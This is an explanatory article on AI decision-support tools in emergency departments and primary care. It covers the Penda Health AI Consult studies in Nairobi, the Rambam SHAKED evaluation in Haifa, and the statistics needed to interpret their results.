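# AI decision support in busy emergency and primary care: aiding clinicians or replacing them

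## Busy clinics, and the roles an AI tool can take in them

Emergency departments and primary care clinics are the places in a health system where most patients arrive without a diagnosis. An emergency department (ED, or A&E in Britain) takes anyone who comes, at any hour, and begins with triage, in which a nurse sorts patients by urgency. Primary care is the family doctor, general practitioner (GP) or local clinic that people go to first for everything else. Both are short of staff time and now have a choice of AI tools. Some are clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician advice, a warning or a risk score about a particular patient. Many newer tools run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can read notes and write advice in ordinary language.

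Vendors and researchers offer such tools for two different roles. In augmentation, an AI tool informs or checks a clinician who still makes the decision. In substitution, the tool makes a decision or does a task that a clinician would otherwise have done, and no clinician decides in that case. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *AI is coming for primary care*, reports from one industry conference that AI may let primary care doctors manage more patients or may replace them. One executive there spoke of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors".

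### Deciding in a crowded department

Acute vertigo is a fair example of the work. Many people with sudden, violent dizziness have something harmless and a few are having a stroke, but the symptoms overlap. Cortese, Ramsay and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding acute vertigo in emergency care in a large London teaching hospital*, interviewed ten emergency doctors and ten patients about the condition. Trained clinicians can distinguish the two well by examining the patient's eye movements at the bedside. But the patient may be vomiting, unwilling to move and able to give only a fragmented history. In a full department, many patients sit on chairs, and one doctor said the examination was nearly impossible there. Another admitted that the staff treat everyone with vertigo as a possible stroke and ring the stroke team for all of them. This reduces the risk of missing a stroke, but it takes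 up specialists' time and slows the queue.

A GP sees a similar mixture, usually milder, and has fewer tests available but can ask the patient to come back next week. GPs are also short of time. Murphy, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Global health worker visit time variation*, pooled studies of visit length and found that visits to a GP averaged 13.4 minutes. In low-income countries, the average across all kinds of health worker was 8.6 minutes, though this is based on only four studies.

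Colleagues, telephones and alarms interrupt doctors as they work. Emergency doctors face an average of 9.7 interruptions an hour and primary care doctors 3.9, according to figures in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*. *Teaching and evaluating multitasking ability in emergency medicine residents* attributes the gap to emergency doctors working among more staff and seeing unscheduled patients. There is little evidence that interruptions cause wrong diagnoses. The three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate* found no effect on diagnostic reasoning. Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, reviewed 19 studies and found that interruptions are associated with heavier mental workload, stress and delay, but only one study measured errors directly. A tool that adds another alert therefore probably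 takes some of the doctor's attention, but the effect on patients is uncertain.

England's A&E departments are supposed to admit, transfer or discharge 95% of patients within four hours, a target they last met in 2013-14. In 2025-26 they managed 74.9%, up from a low of 70.8% three years earlier, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E*. Church (2026), in *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon*, quotes the president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine as saying that more than 170,000 people waited over 12 hours in October 2026. In the United States, Cairns, Ashman and Kang (2024), in *Emergency Department Visit Rates by Selected Characteristics*, counted 47 emergency department visits for every 100 people in 2022. The National Audit Office traces much of the delay in England to the flow of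 patients through the rest of the hospital, and a quicker diagnosis does little for a patient who is waiting for a ward bed.

### How often the diagnosis is wrong

Estimates of diagnostic error vary because researchers count different things. The best-known American estimate comes from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). As Springston reports in *Several Groups 'Deeply Concerned' About AHRQ's ED Diagnostics Report*, the agency estimated that 5.7% of emergency department visits, or 7.4 million patients a year, involve a misdiagnosis, and that 0.3% of visits result in serious harm from one. Emergency medicine organisations objected in a letter that the report was misleading.

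Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, note that the agency's totals extrapolate from four small studies outside the US. They used records from Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, to examine 302,837 admissions for ten dangerous conditions, including heart attack and stroke. In 4.5% of these admissions, an ED had sent the patient home in the previous nine days. Some of those earlier visits were unrelated to the later emergency, so they subtracted the share of comparable people who visit an ED and go home in any nine days, about 1.2%, which left 3.2%. The rate ranged from 2.1% for bleeding within the brain to 15.6% for spinal abscess, a rare infection. These are shares of admissions, not of ED visits, and Lin and colleagues could not confirm that any particular discharge was a mistake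 without the medical notes.

A Swiss figure looks much worse, but it covers only patients ill enough to be admitted. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, followed 515 patients from one ED onto the medical wards. Compared with the ward's diagnosis, the ED's was wrong, missing or late for 10.1% of them. The ward also had days to observe these patients, while the ED had hours.

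In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (2021), Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues had pairs of GPs review the records of 2,057 consultations from 2013 and 2014 at 21 English general practices. The pairs eventually agreed that the doctor had missed a chance to make a correct or timely diagnosis in 4.3% of consultations. They judged that 37% of those misses caused moderate or severe avoidable harm, or roughly one consultation in 60. When they read the records separately, both reviewers saw a missed chance in 35 consultations, and only one did in another 172. What counts as an error is partly a matter of opinion, even for experienced GPs with months of hindsight, which makes it hard to score an AI tool against "the right answer".

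### One man with chest pain

Chest pain is one of the complaints for which a missed diagnosis can seriously harm the patient. *Learning from diagnostic errors to improve patient safety* covers 217 incident reports of diagnostic error from services where GPs work in or beside emergency departments. Eighteen involved chest pain, and 15 of those were cases of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attack.

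Suppose a man of 58 comes to an emergency department (ED) with chest pain that began two hours ago. His electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) looks normal. He may well have indigestion or a strained muscle. He could also have a heart attack that does not yet show on the ECG, or a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. Blood-thinning drugs given for a heart attack can make such a tear worse. An AI tool might take any of five roles in his care.

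The most modest role is answering questions. The doctor types one, such as how soon after the pain starts a blood test can rule out a heart attack, and reads the reply. Because the tool responds only when asked, it cannot help with a danger she has not thought of.

Software that gives warnings without being asked avoids that problem. It monitors the patient's record and puts a message on the doctor's screen when his second blood test comes back abnormal, so it can alert a doctor who has lost track of him in the rush. But each warning is another interruption, and whoever sets the threshold has to trade missed cases against false alarms.

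In the checking role, the tool gives its output only after she has made a diagnosis and a plan. She has written "indigestion" and plans to send him home. The software compares this plan with the notes and flags that the nurse recorded different blood pressures in his two arms, a possible sign of a torn aorta, and that nobody has ordered a scan. Because she reached her diagnosis before seeing the software's output, the two assessments are at least partly independent.

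A tool that proposes a plan for approval reverses the order. It drafts the diagnosis, test orders and discharge letter, and she then signs, edits or rejects them. This puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can change, what the AI proposes before it takes effect. Her approval is a stronger check if she has examined the man than if she has only read the draft.

Finally, the tool can act alone. The man describes his pain to an app at home, and the app either recommends an antacid or calls an ambulance. No clinician makes that decision, though clinicians might later audit a sample of such cases.

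An AI tool that doesn't act alone formally counts as augmentation, but when a doctor signs forty of its drafts an hour, it is close to replacement. Clinicians mostly want to keep the decision themselves, and professional bodies agree. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care, for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. About 75% would trust AI advice about a stable patient, but only 44% would trust it about an ED patient whose problem is still unclear, which is arguably where a second opinion would be most useful. The cases were hypothetical, and clinicians who use a working tool every day may come to feel differently.

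The same AI product can substitute for a clinician in one task and augment a clinician in another, so whether it "replaces clinicians" has to be asked about each task. Suppose a hospital sends a man home and an LLM phones him the next day to ask about his pain. The LLM substitutes for the nurse who used to make that call. It then augments the doctor's diagnosis by giving her a summary, which includes the fact that the pain has moved to his back, and she decides whether to bring him in. The way one task is done can also affect the other. A nurse might have heard that he was short of breath, and if the LLM's summary leaves that out, the doctor still makes the decision but with worse information.

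### How the pairing fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. For example, a doctor notices a man's unequal blood pressures and is about to order a scan, but she sends him home because the tool rates him low-risk. Wrongful override is when a clinician rejects machine advice that is right. In the same case, the tool might flag a possible torn aorta, and the doctor might read the warning but dismiss it because the man looks too well.

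Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings after receiving too many of them. The message about the aorta is the doctor's fortieth of the shift, and she closes it unread because the other 39 came to nothing. The result for the patient is the same as if she had read it and disagreed, but the remedy is different. A better explanation might change a doctor's mind, but only if she reads the warning.

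Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's skill through reliance on a tool, and it develops more slowly than automation bias. For example, a clinician who has spent years using software that interprets every ECG might misread one when the system is down. Deskilling is easiest to see when the tool is off, whereas automation bias causes harm while the tool is running. Researchers have looked for deskilling in colonoscopy.

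In the Atlanta survey, 79% agreed that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk. Overreliance is hard to measure. A doctor who dismisses nine warnings in ten may be tired, mistaken or right, and the override rate alone is not enough to determine which. Someone has to find out what the patients actually had. Training doctors to doubt the AI should reduce automation bias, but unless it also teaches them when to doubt, it will lead to more wrongful overrides.

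### Measuring whether it helped

A process measure records what clinicians did, such as whether the recorded diagnosis was appropriate, while an outcome measure records what happened to patients, such as death, admission to hospital or failure to recover. An improvement in process does not necessarily mean an improvement in outcome.

The English GP figures show why that is risky. In 1,000 consultations there would be about 43 missed chances at diagnosis, and about 16 of them would do moderate or severe harm. A tool that prevented a quarter of the misses, spread evenly across the more and less harmful ones, would prevent about 11 errors, including four that would have done such harm. If it mostly caught the easy and harmless ones, it might prevent the same 11 errors but only one such harm, or none. The process measure would be the same in both cases, and a trial would need a great many patients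 to detect the difference in harm. Lin and colleagues also cite work on spinal abscess in which efforts to reduce misdiagnosis led to more testing without improving accuracy.

In the same data, among patients admitted with bleeding within the brain, 31.5% of those whom an ED had recently sent home died within 30 days, compared with 37.5% of the rest. The patients sent home probably had smaller bleeds, and the data exclude anyone who died before getting back to hospital, so the lower death rate is not evidence that missing a brain bleed helps patients.

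A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages, so a fall from 37.5% to 31.5% is six percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies; for that six-point fall, it runs from 2.4 to 9.6 points. An odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another, where odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups.

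In the Swiss study, 17% of patients with a discrepant diagnosis later moved to another unit in the hospital, against 5.8% of the others. The odds ratio is about 3.3 (17/83 divided by 5.8/94.2), somewhat higher than the ratio of the percentages, 2.9. For deaths, the odds ratio after adjustment for age, sex and triage category was 1.70, with an interval from 0.61 to 4.76. Because that interval includes 1, the study does not show whether patients with a discrepant diagnosis were more likely to die.

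### When two are better than one

Suppose a doctor and an AI tool each make a yes-or-no decision about the same 100 patients. The tool is right for 90, the doctor is right for 85, and both are wrong for five. They then agree correctly on 80 and disagree on 15, of which the tool has ten right and the doctor five. If the doctor always follows the tool, she gets 90 right, the same as the tool alone. If she chooses at random whenever they disagree, she averages 87.5, which is worse than the tool alone. For the pair to beat either alone, she has to settle more than ten of the 15 disagreements correctly. The most they can get right by choosing between their two answers is 95.

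Whether a clinician with a tool does better than either alone depends on whether the two make different mistakes, and on whether the clinician can tell which one is wrong about a particular patient. A heavy workload could make the combination more or less useful. A rushed doctor may miss more that a tool could catch, but she also has less time to work out which is right when they disagree. Crowding also makes replacing the doctor attractive, since a tool that needs a doctor's approval for every patient still has to wait for the doctor.

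## A checking tool in Nairobi primary care clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which are open day and night and see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers in Kenya have three years of training and a year of supervised practice, and they diagnose and prescribe on their own. Since 2024, those at Penda have had an AI tool called AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's LLM GPT-4o. The clinical officer examines the patient and types her notes, the LLM comments on them, and she decides whether to change anything.

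Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which the tool helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart, because his pulse was fast. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day.

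### From a button to a background check

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button. The clinician chose the kind of feedback, from a short summary to a full consultation, and the software sent the visit record to GPT-4o without the patient's name. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, whereas use of a different tool in a Haifa emergency department fell. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that clinicians used AI Consult in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations from July to September 2024. By September, one clinic was using it for 81% of consultations and another for 41%.

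Staff told Obong'o and colleagues that they often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar and saved it for the hard ones. Slow internet also put them off. A clinician who uses the tool only when unsure gets no help when she is confident but wrong. Njeri was sure the baby had a cold, so with the first version she might never have clicked.

For the safety evaluation, Agweyu and colleagues had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 consultations in which the clinician had requested the longest form of feedback. The clinicians changed nothing in response to the feedback in 62% of these consultations. The doctors saw a safety concern in the original notes of 547 patients, most often an unsuitable drug or a serious possibility the clinician had not considered. The LLM's advice led the clinician to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of these cases (22%).

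Reviewers also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the LLM's responses (7.8%), and clinicians fully or partly adopted them in 67 of those cases (58%). Follow-up reviews found that no patient came to harm as a result. Clinicians followed good advice only 22% of the time, but the gap probably overstates how persuasive the bad advice was, and therefore the degree of automation bias. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the cases that reviewers had rated as major safety concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians follow that kind of advice by leaving their plan unchanged, whereas good advice usually requires them to change it.

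The LLM made some mistakes because it lacked information about local practice. It interpreted "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level. Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that it recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya and mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Clinicians can easily spot such mistakes, and may have become less willing to listen to the LLM's good advice as a result.

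Penda removed the button in January 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version. Whenever the clinician moves on from one part of the record (the complaint, the notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the drugs), the software sends everything she has written so far to GPT-4o. The LLM returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. After Penda fixed early delays, this took under three seconds on average. Green shows a tick and means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell, which she can open or ignore. Red opens a message that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she does not have to change her plan.

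Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained her plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Penda also had trouble setting the threshold for a red alert. Missing vital signs always count as red, but Penda relaxed the rule for incomplete medical histories because it produced too many alerts.

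The second version of the software checked every visit, so clinicians no longer had to ask for a check, but at first this did little to get them to act on the results. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of some part of the record still came back red. In the early weeks, the rate was 35–40% for clinicians with the tool and about the same for colleagues without it, whose records the software checked without showing them the results.

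### Fewer errors in the notes

Those colleagues served as the comparison group in a quality-improvement study by Penda and OpenAI, which OpenAI funded. In each of 15 clinics, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The study covers about 40,000 visits. The first month was for learning and fixing the tool, so the main results come from March and April.

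Korom and colleagues had 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The doctors did not know which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from one to five, and a score of one or two counted as an error. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

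The 57% error rate in Nairobi is not directly comparable with the 4.3% of English GP consultations in which reviewers saw a missed chance at diagnosis, because the Nairobi raters had a much lower bar for errors. They could, for instance, mark a clinician down for leaving out advice to the patient. They also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of doctors scored 0.23 on whether a diagnosis was an error and 0.22 on whether a treatment was.

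A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because the clinicians had been writing notes to satisfy an LLM.

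Evidence from Nigeria suggests that the concern about notes is justified. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, 2026) compares health workers' plans with and without LLM feedback. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the plans made with the LLM, but clinic doctors who examined and treated the same patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Neither group knew which plans had been made with the LLM. The health workers had changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients, so they were listening to the advice.

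### Coaching, and two deaths

Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts from the first month, found them mostly sound and began to coach the clinicians who were leaving them unresolved. Clinicians with the tool were told how often they left alerts in red and how they ranked against their colleagues. Each clinic also had a respected colleague who championed the tool and helped others use it. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. Before March, diagnostic errors had fallen by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, but neither reduction was distinguishable from zero. Coaching is a likely reason for the later improvement, but Penda was also making the software faster and more reliable in those weeks, so the two effects are hard to separate.

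Clinicians also began to trigger fewer alerts. In the group with the tool, the share of visits with a red result on the first check of some part of the record fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% by the end. In the other group, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues believe that clinicians were learning from the tool, which would be the opposite of deskilling. That is plausible, but some of what they learned may have been how to write notes that avoid a red result. Nobody tested whether the improvement lasted without the tool.

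The extra care lengthened the median visit from 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 with it, and the difference was largest in visits with many checks. Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, so three more minutes for each would make the queue noticeably longer.

Patients did about equally well in both groups. When Penda phoned eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered. Such answers are also a doubtful measure of the quality of care. Patients who had received inappropriate drugs, in the raters' judgment, were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate drugs (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they came for.

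Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and two of them concerned deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a rapid heartbeat, whose clinician did not have the tool. The silent check produced several red results recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. It produced several red alerts recommending that she reassess the baby's breathing and give oxygen. This was early in the first month, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether she saw them.

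Korom and colleagues judge that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths, and they found no case in which its advice had caused harm. The alerts seem to have been right about both patients, but red alerts were common. In the group without the tool, about 40% of visits ended with a red rating, and nearly all of those patients survived. A clinician who saw the alerts for the two who died would still have had to recognise that these were urgent.

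### The randomised trial

The quality-improvement study did not establish whether patients benefit, and a mostly different group of researchers tested this with the same tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

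The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two Kenyan family doctors from a panel of six then judged each reported event. Neither the researchers who called nor the doctors knew which group a patient was in.

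Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted estimate favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital, too few to compare usefully.

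The process measures looked much better. The panel reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits, and the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool (interval 1.28 to 2.36). The odds ratio was 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan and 1.68 for comprehensive notes. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both, although visits with the tool ran very slightly longer overall, so the three-minute difference from a few months earlier did not recur.

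Most of the improvement disappeared when Agweyu and colleagues counted specific actions instead of rating notes. Among patients with a temperature of 38°C or more, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, which is no real difference. By the panel's standard, the decision to give or withhold antibiotics was correct in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or to refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. Clinicians may have habits about antibiotics and fever that an on-screen message does not change. These results also fit the Nigerian finding that notes can improve more than care does.

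The tool cost about four US cents per patient to run, not counting the cost of building the software, connecting it to the medical record or training staff. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which more than covered the LLM's fees. Clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. Agweyu and colleagues did the cost analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

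### Why the adjusted result points the other way

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, giving an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08, but the adjusted odds ratio favours the tool. This reversal probably arises because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians rather than patients, and by chance some clinics had most of their patients in one group. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 with it and 585 without.

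If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman, because its patients are sicker or for some other reason, the group with the tool will look worse even if the tool helps. The table illustrates this with patient numbers close to those of the two clinics, but the failure rates are invented.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 20 of 400 (5%) | 44 of 1,100 (4%) |
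| Pipeline | 12 of 600 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Both together | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 45 of 1,200 (3.75%) |

In this example, the tool lowers the failure rate by one percentage point at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients seen with it come from the clinic where failure is common. The trial's statistical model avoids this problem by giving each clinic its own baseline, so it mostly compares patients within the same clinic, which is fairer. Agweyu and colleagues report uneven patient numbers but give no failure rates for individual clinics, so readers cannot check whether the unevenness reversed the result.

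They also report that the estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. Their model estimates all the clinics together and pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the 14 estimates are weaker evidence than 14 separate results would be. Michigan Public describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and the actual number of failures was higher with the tool.

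### A thousand red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and how clinicians responded to them. The panel rated the LLM's advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, a combined 92%. It was neutral about 40 and considered 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Clinicians followed all of the advice in 195 cases, part of it in 573 and none of it in 232. The panel thought that their choice to follow it or not was justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Even if all 232 decisions to ignore the advice were unjustified, clinicians had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified cases. They may typically have fixed one problem and left another, for example by adding a missing test but keeping an unnecessary drug.

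This looks like wrongful override on a large scale, though some of it may be alert fatigue. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert, but they may click without reading it. Some may also have had good reasons that they did not record. A clinical officer can see how ill a child looks and knows whether the family can afford a test, while the panel had only the record. One clinician in the earlier study complained that the tool gave her a red alert for prescribing injections even when she had written that the patient was vomiting and could keep nothing down. Reasons like these probably account for some of the 716, but it is hard to believe that they account for most.

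### Why patients did no better

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses go away on their own. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In the quality-improvement study, raters saw a treatment error in about half of all visits, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better after eight days. A tool could therefore prevent many such errors with little effect on recovery. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, for whom a missed warning could matter most.

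Two weeks is also a short time to see a benefit. If Njeri had mistaken the baby's heart defect for a cold and sent him home, he might well have seemed fine on day 14, and his visit would have counted as a success. Missed high blood pressure or diabetes could also go unnoticed at two weeks, because both do their damage over years. But the tool did not lead to more diagnoses of high blood pressure, so the trial gives no particular reason to expect a delayed benefit for that condition.

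The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They write that failures were rarer than they had anticipated, but the rate in the group without the tool was 2%, as they had planned. It was unrealistic to hope that advice on a screen would halve the failure rate. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 patients. Enrolling that many at Penda's clinics would take more than three years at the trial's rate.

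The result does not rule out a useful benefit. The model's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is fair in absolute terms, but an odds ratio of 0.55, the lower end of its interval, would cut failures by nearly half. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so five fewer failures per 1,000 would mean 2,000 fewer a year, if the estimate is right and applies to all of them.

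Good care at Penda before the tool arrived is a less convincing explanation. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, and an older rule-based system had already raised their adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. This may have left less room for improvement than at a typical Kenyan clinic. But there was still plenty to improve, since doctors in the safety evaluation found safety concerns in 37% of the original notes.

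Clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts in the review, which must have weakened the tool's effect. The trial added no incentives or pressure to use the tool, whereas the earlier study had relied on weekly coaching. Earlier use of AI Consult may also have improved care in the control group. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in mostly the same clinics, so some of the clinicians now working without the tool had probably used it before. Anything they had learned from it would shrink the difference between the groups. Even so, better compliance could only have helped patients whose recovery within two weeks depended on the advice, and they were probably a small minority.

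The last explanation is the age of the model. By mid-2025, OpenAI had a stronger model for health questions, o3. Korom and colleagues say that Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because late advice is little use in a short visit. A newer model could improve only slightly on the red alerts, since 92% of them were sound, but it might do better on the problems that GPT-4o missed. In the 2025 study, when the tool's final rating of a treatment was green, the raters still found an error in 34% of cases. Their standard was strict, and some of those errors were surely trivial. But the panel in the trial reviewed only red alerts, so it could not have found a dangerous case that the tool had marked green.

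## A language model in a Haifa emergency department

Rambam Health Care Campus, a large hospital in Haifa, Israel, began using an AI tool called SHAKED in its emergency departments around the start of 2026. Shahar Shelly, who directs the hospital's neurology department, led its development. SHAKED runs on several LLMs and, like AI Consult in Nairobi, advises clinicians, who make the decisions themselves. In a four-week evaluation, doctors in Haifa opened SHAKED less as the weeks passed and also less as each shift went on, whereas clinicians in Nairobi used AI Consult more over the months until Penda made it automatic.

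SHAKED reads the patient's history and laboratory results, compares the case with similar ones and suggests diagnoses and treatments, according to Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026). It also advises on whether the patient needs a scan and how urgently, and updates its recommendations with every new result. A doctor can type a question about the patient's past instead of searching through dozens of old visits. The doctor apparently has to open the tool for most of this, but SHAKED also sends automatic alerts to doctors' computers when patients who looked stable at triage may soon get worse.

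The hospital's doctors describe cases in which SHAKED helped. A young woman arrived with one side of her face paralyzed, and the team was preparing an urgent CT scan for a suspected stroke. SHAKED flagged a complex dental procedure from two weeks earlier, and a jaw specialist found acute gum inflammation instead. In the children's department, SHAKED retrieved the record of a four-month-old girl with a broken thigh, who had been seen a month earlier for a different injury, and flagged possible abuse. Idit Pasternak, the head of that department, said the team would have consulted a specialist about the girl anyway, so the tool may mainly have saved time. Success stories like these cannot show how often SHAKED raises a false suspicion or misses a real danger.

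### Four weeks in two units

The evaluation, published in *Nature Medicine*, followed 1,138 patients in two emergency units that ran side by side, only one of which gave its doctors SHAKED. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the tool made no difference, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

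A sample of 100 is small, so the true rate of bad outputs could be around 5% even though the sample contained only one. "Appropriate" is also a modest standard, because advice that repeats what the doctor has already decided can meet it without helping the patient.

The absence of adverse events is only partly reassuring. As a rule of thumb, when nothing goes wrong for *n* patients, the true rate of harm could still be as high as three in *n*, which here is about one patient in 380. By a disputed American estimate, 0.3% of emergency visits end in serious harm from a misdiagnosis, which would mean three or four cases among 1,138 patients. If SHAKED had halved or doubled that number, a study of this size would probably not have detected the change.

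The hospital also planned to study whether doctors diagnose more accurately with the tool. Rambam Health Care Campus' *Artificial Intelligence as a Decision Making Tool in Emergency Department*, a trial registration for up to 20,000 patients, describes what is probably the same system, though it does not use that system's name. The plan includes comparing the LLM's recommendations with what happened to past patients and checking how well the model works in a hospital that uses both Hebrew and English.

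### From the first hour to the eighth

Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83).

A 28% cut in the odds lowers the chance by less than 28 percentage points, but it compounds each hour. Suppose a doctor opens SHAKED for 60% of the patients she sees in the first hour of an eight-hour shift. Her odds of opening it are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 0.72 for each later hour gives the figures below.

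| Hour of the shift | Odds of opening SHAKED | Chance of opening it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.08 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.78 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 6 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 7 | 0.21 | 17% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 13% |

By the eighth hour, the odds that she opens the tool are a tenth of what they were in the first. If she sees two patients an hour, she opens it for five or six of her 16 patients, compared with nearly ten at her first-hour rate. The starting figure of 60% is invented, and the calculation assumes that each hour cuts the odds by the same proportion. The confidence interval is also wide, giving an eighth-hour figure anywhere from 5% to 29%.

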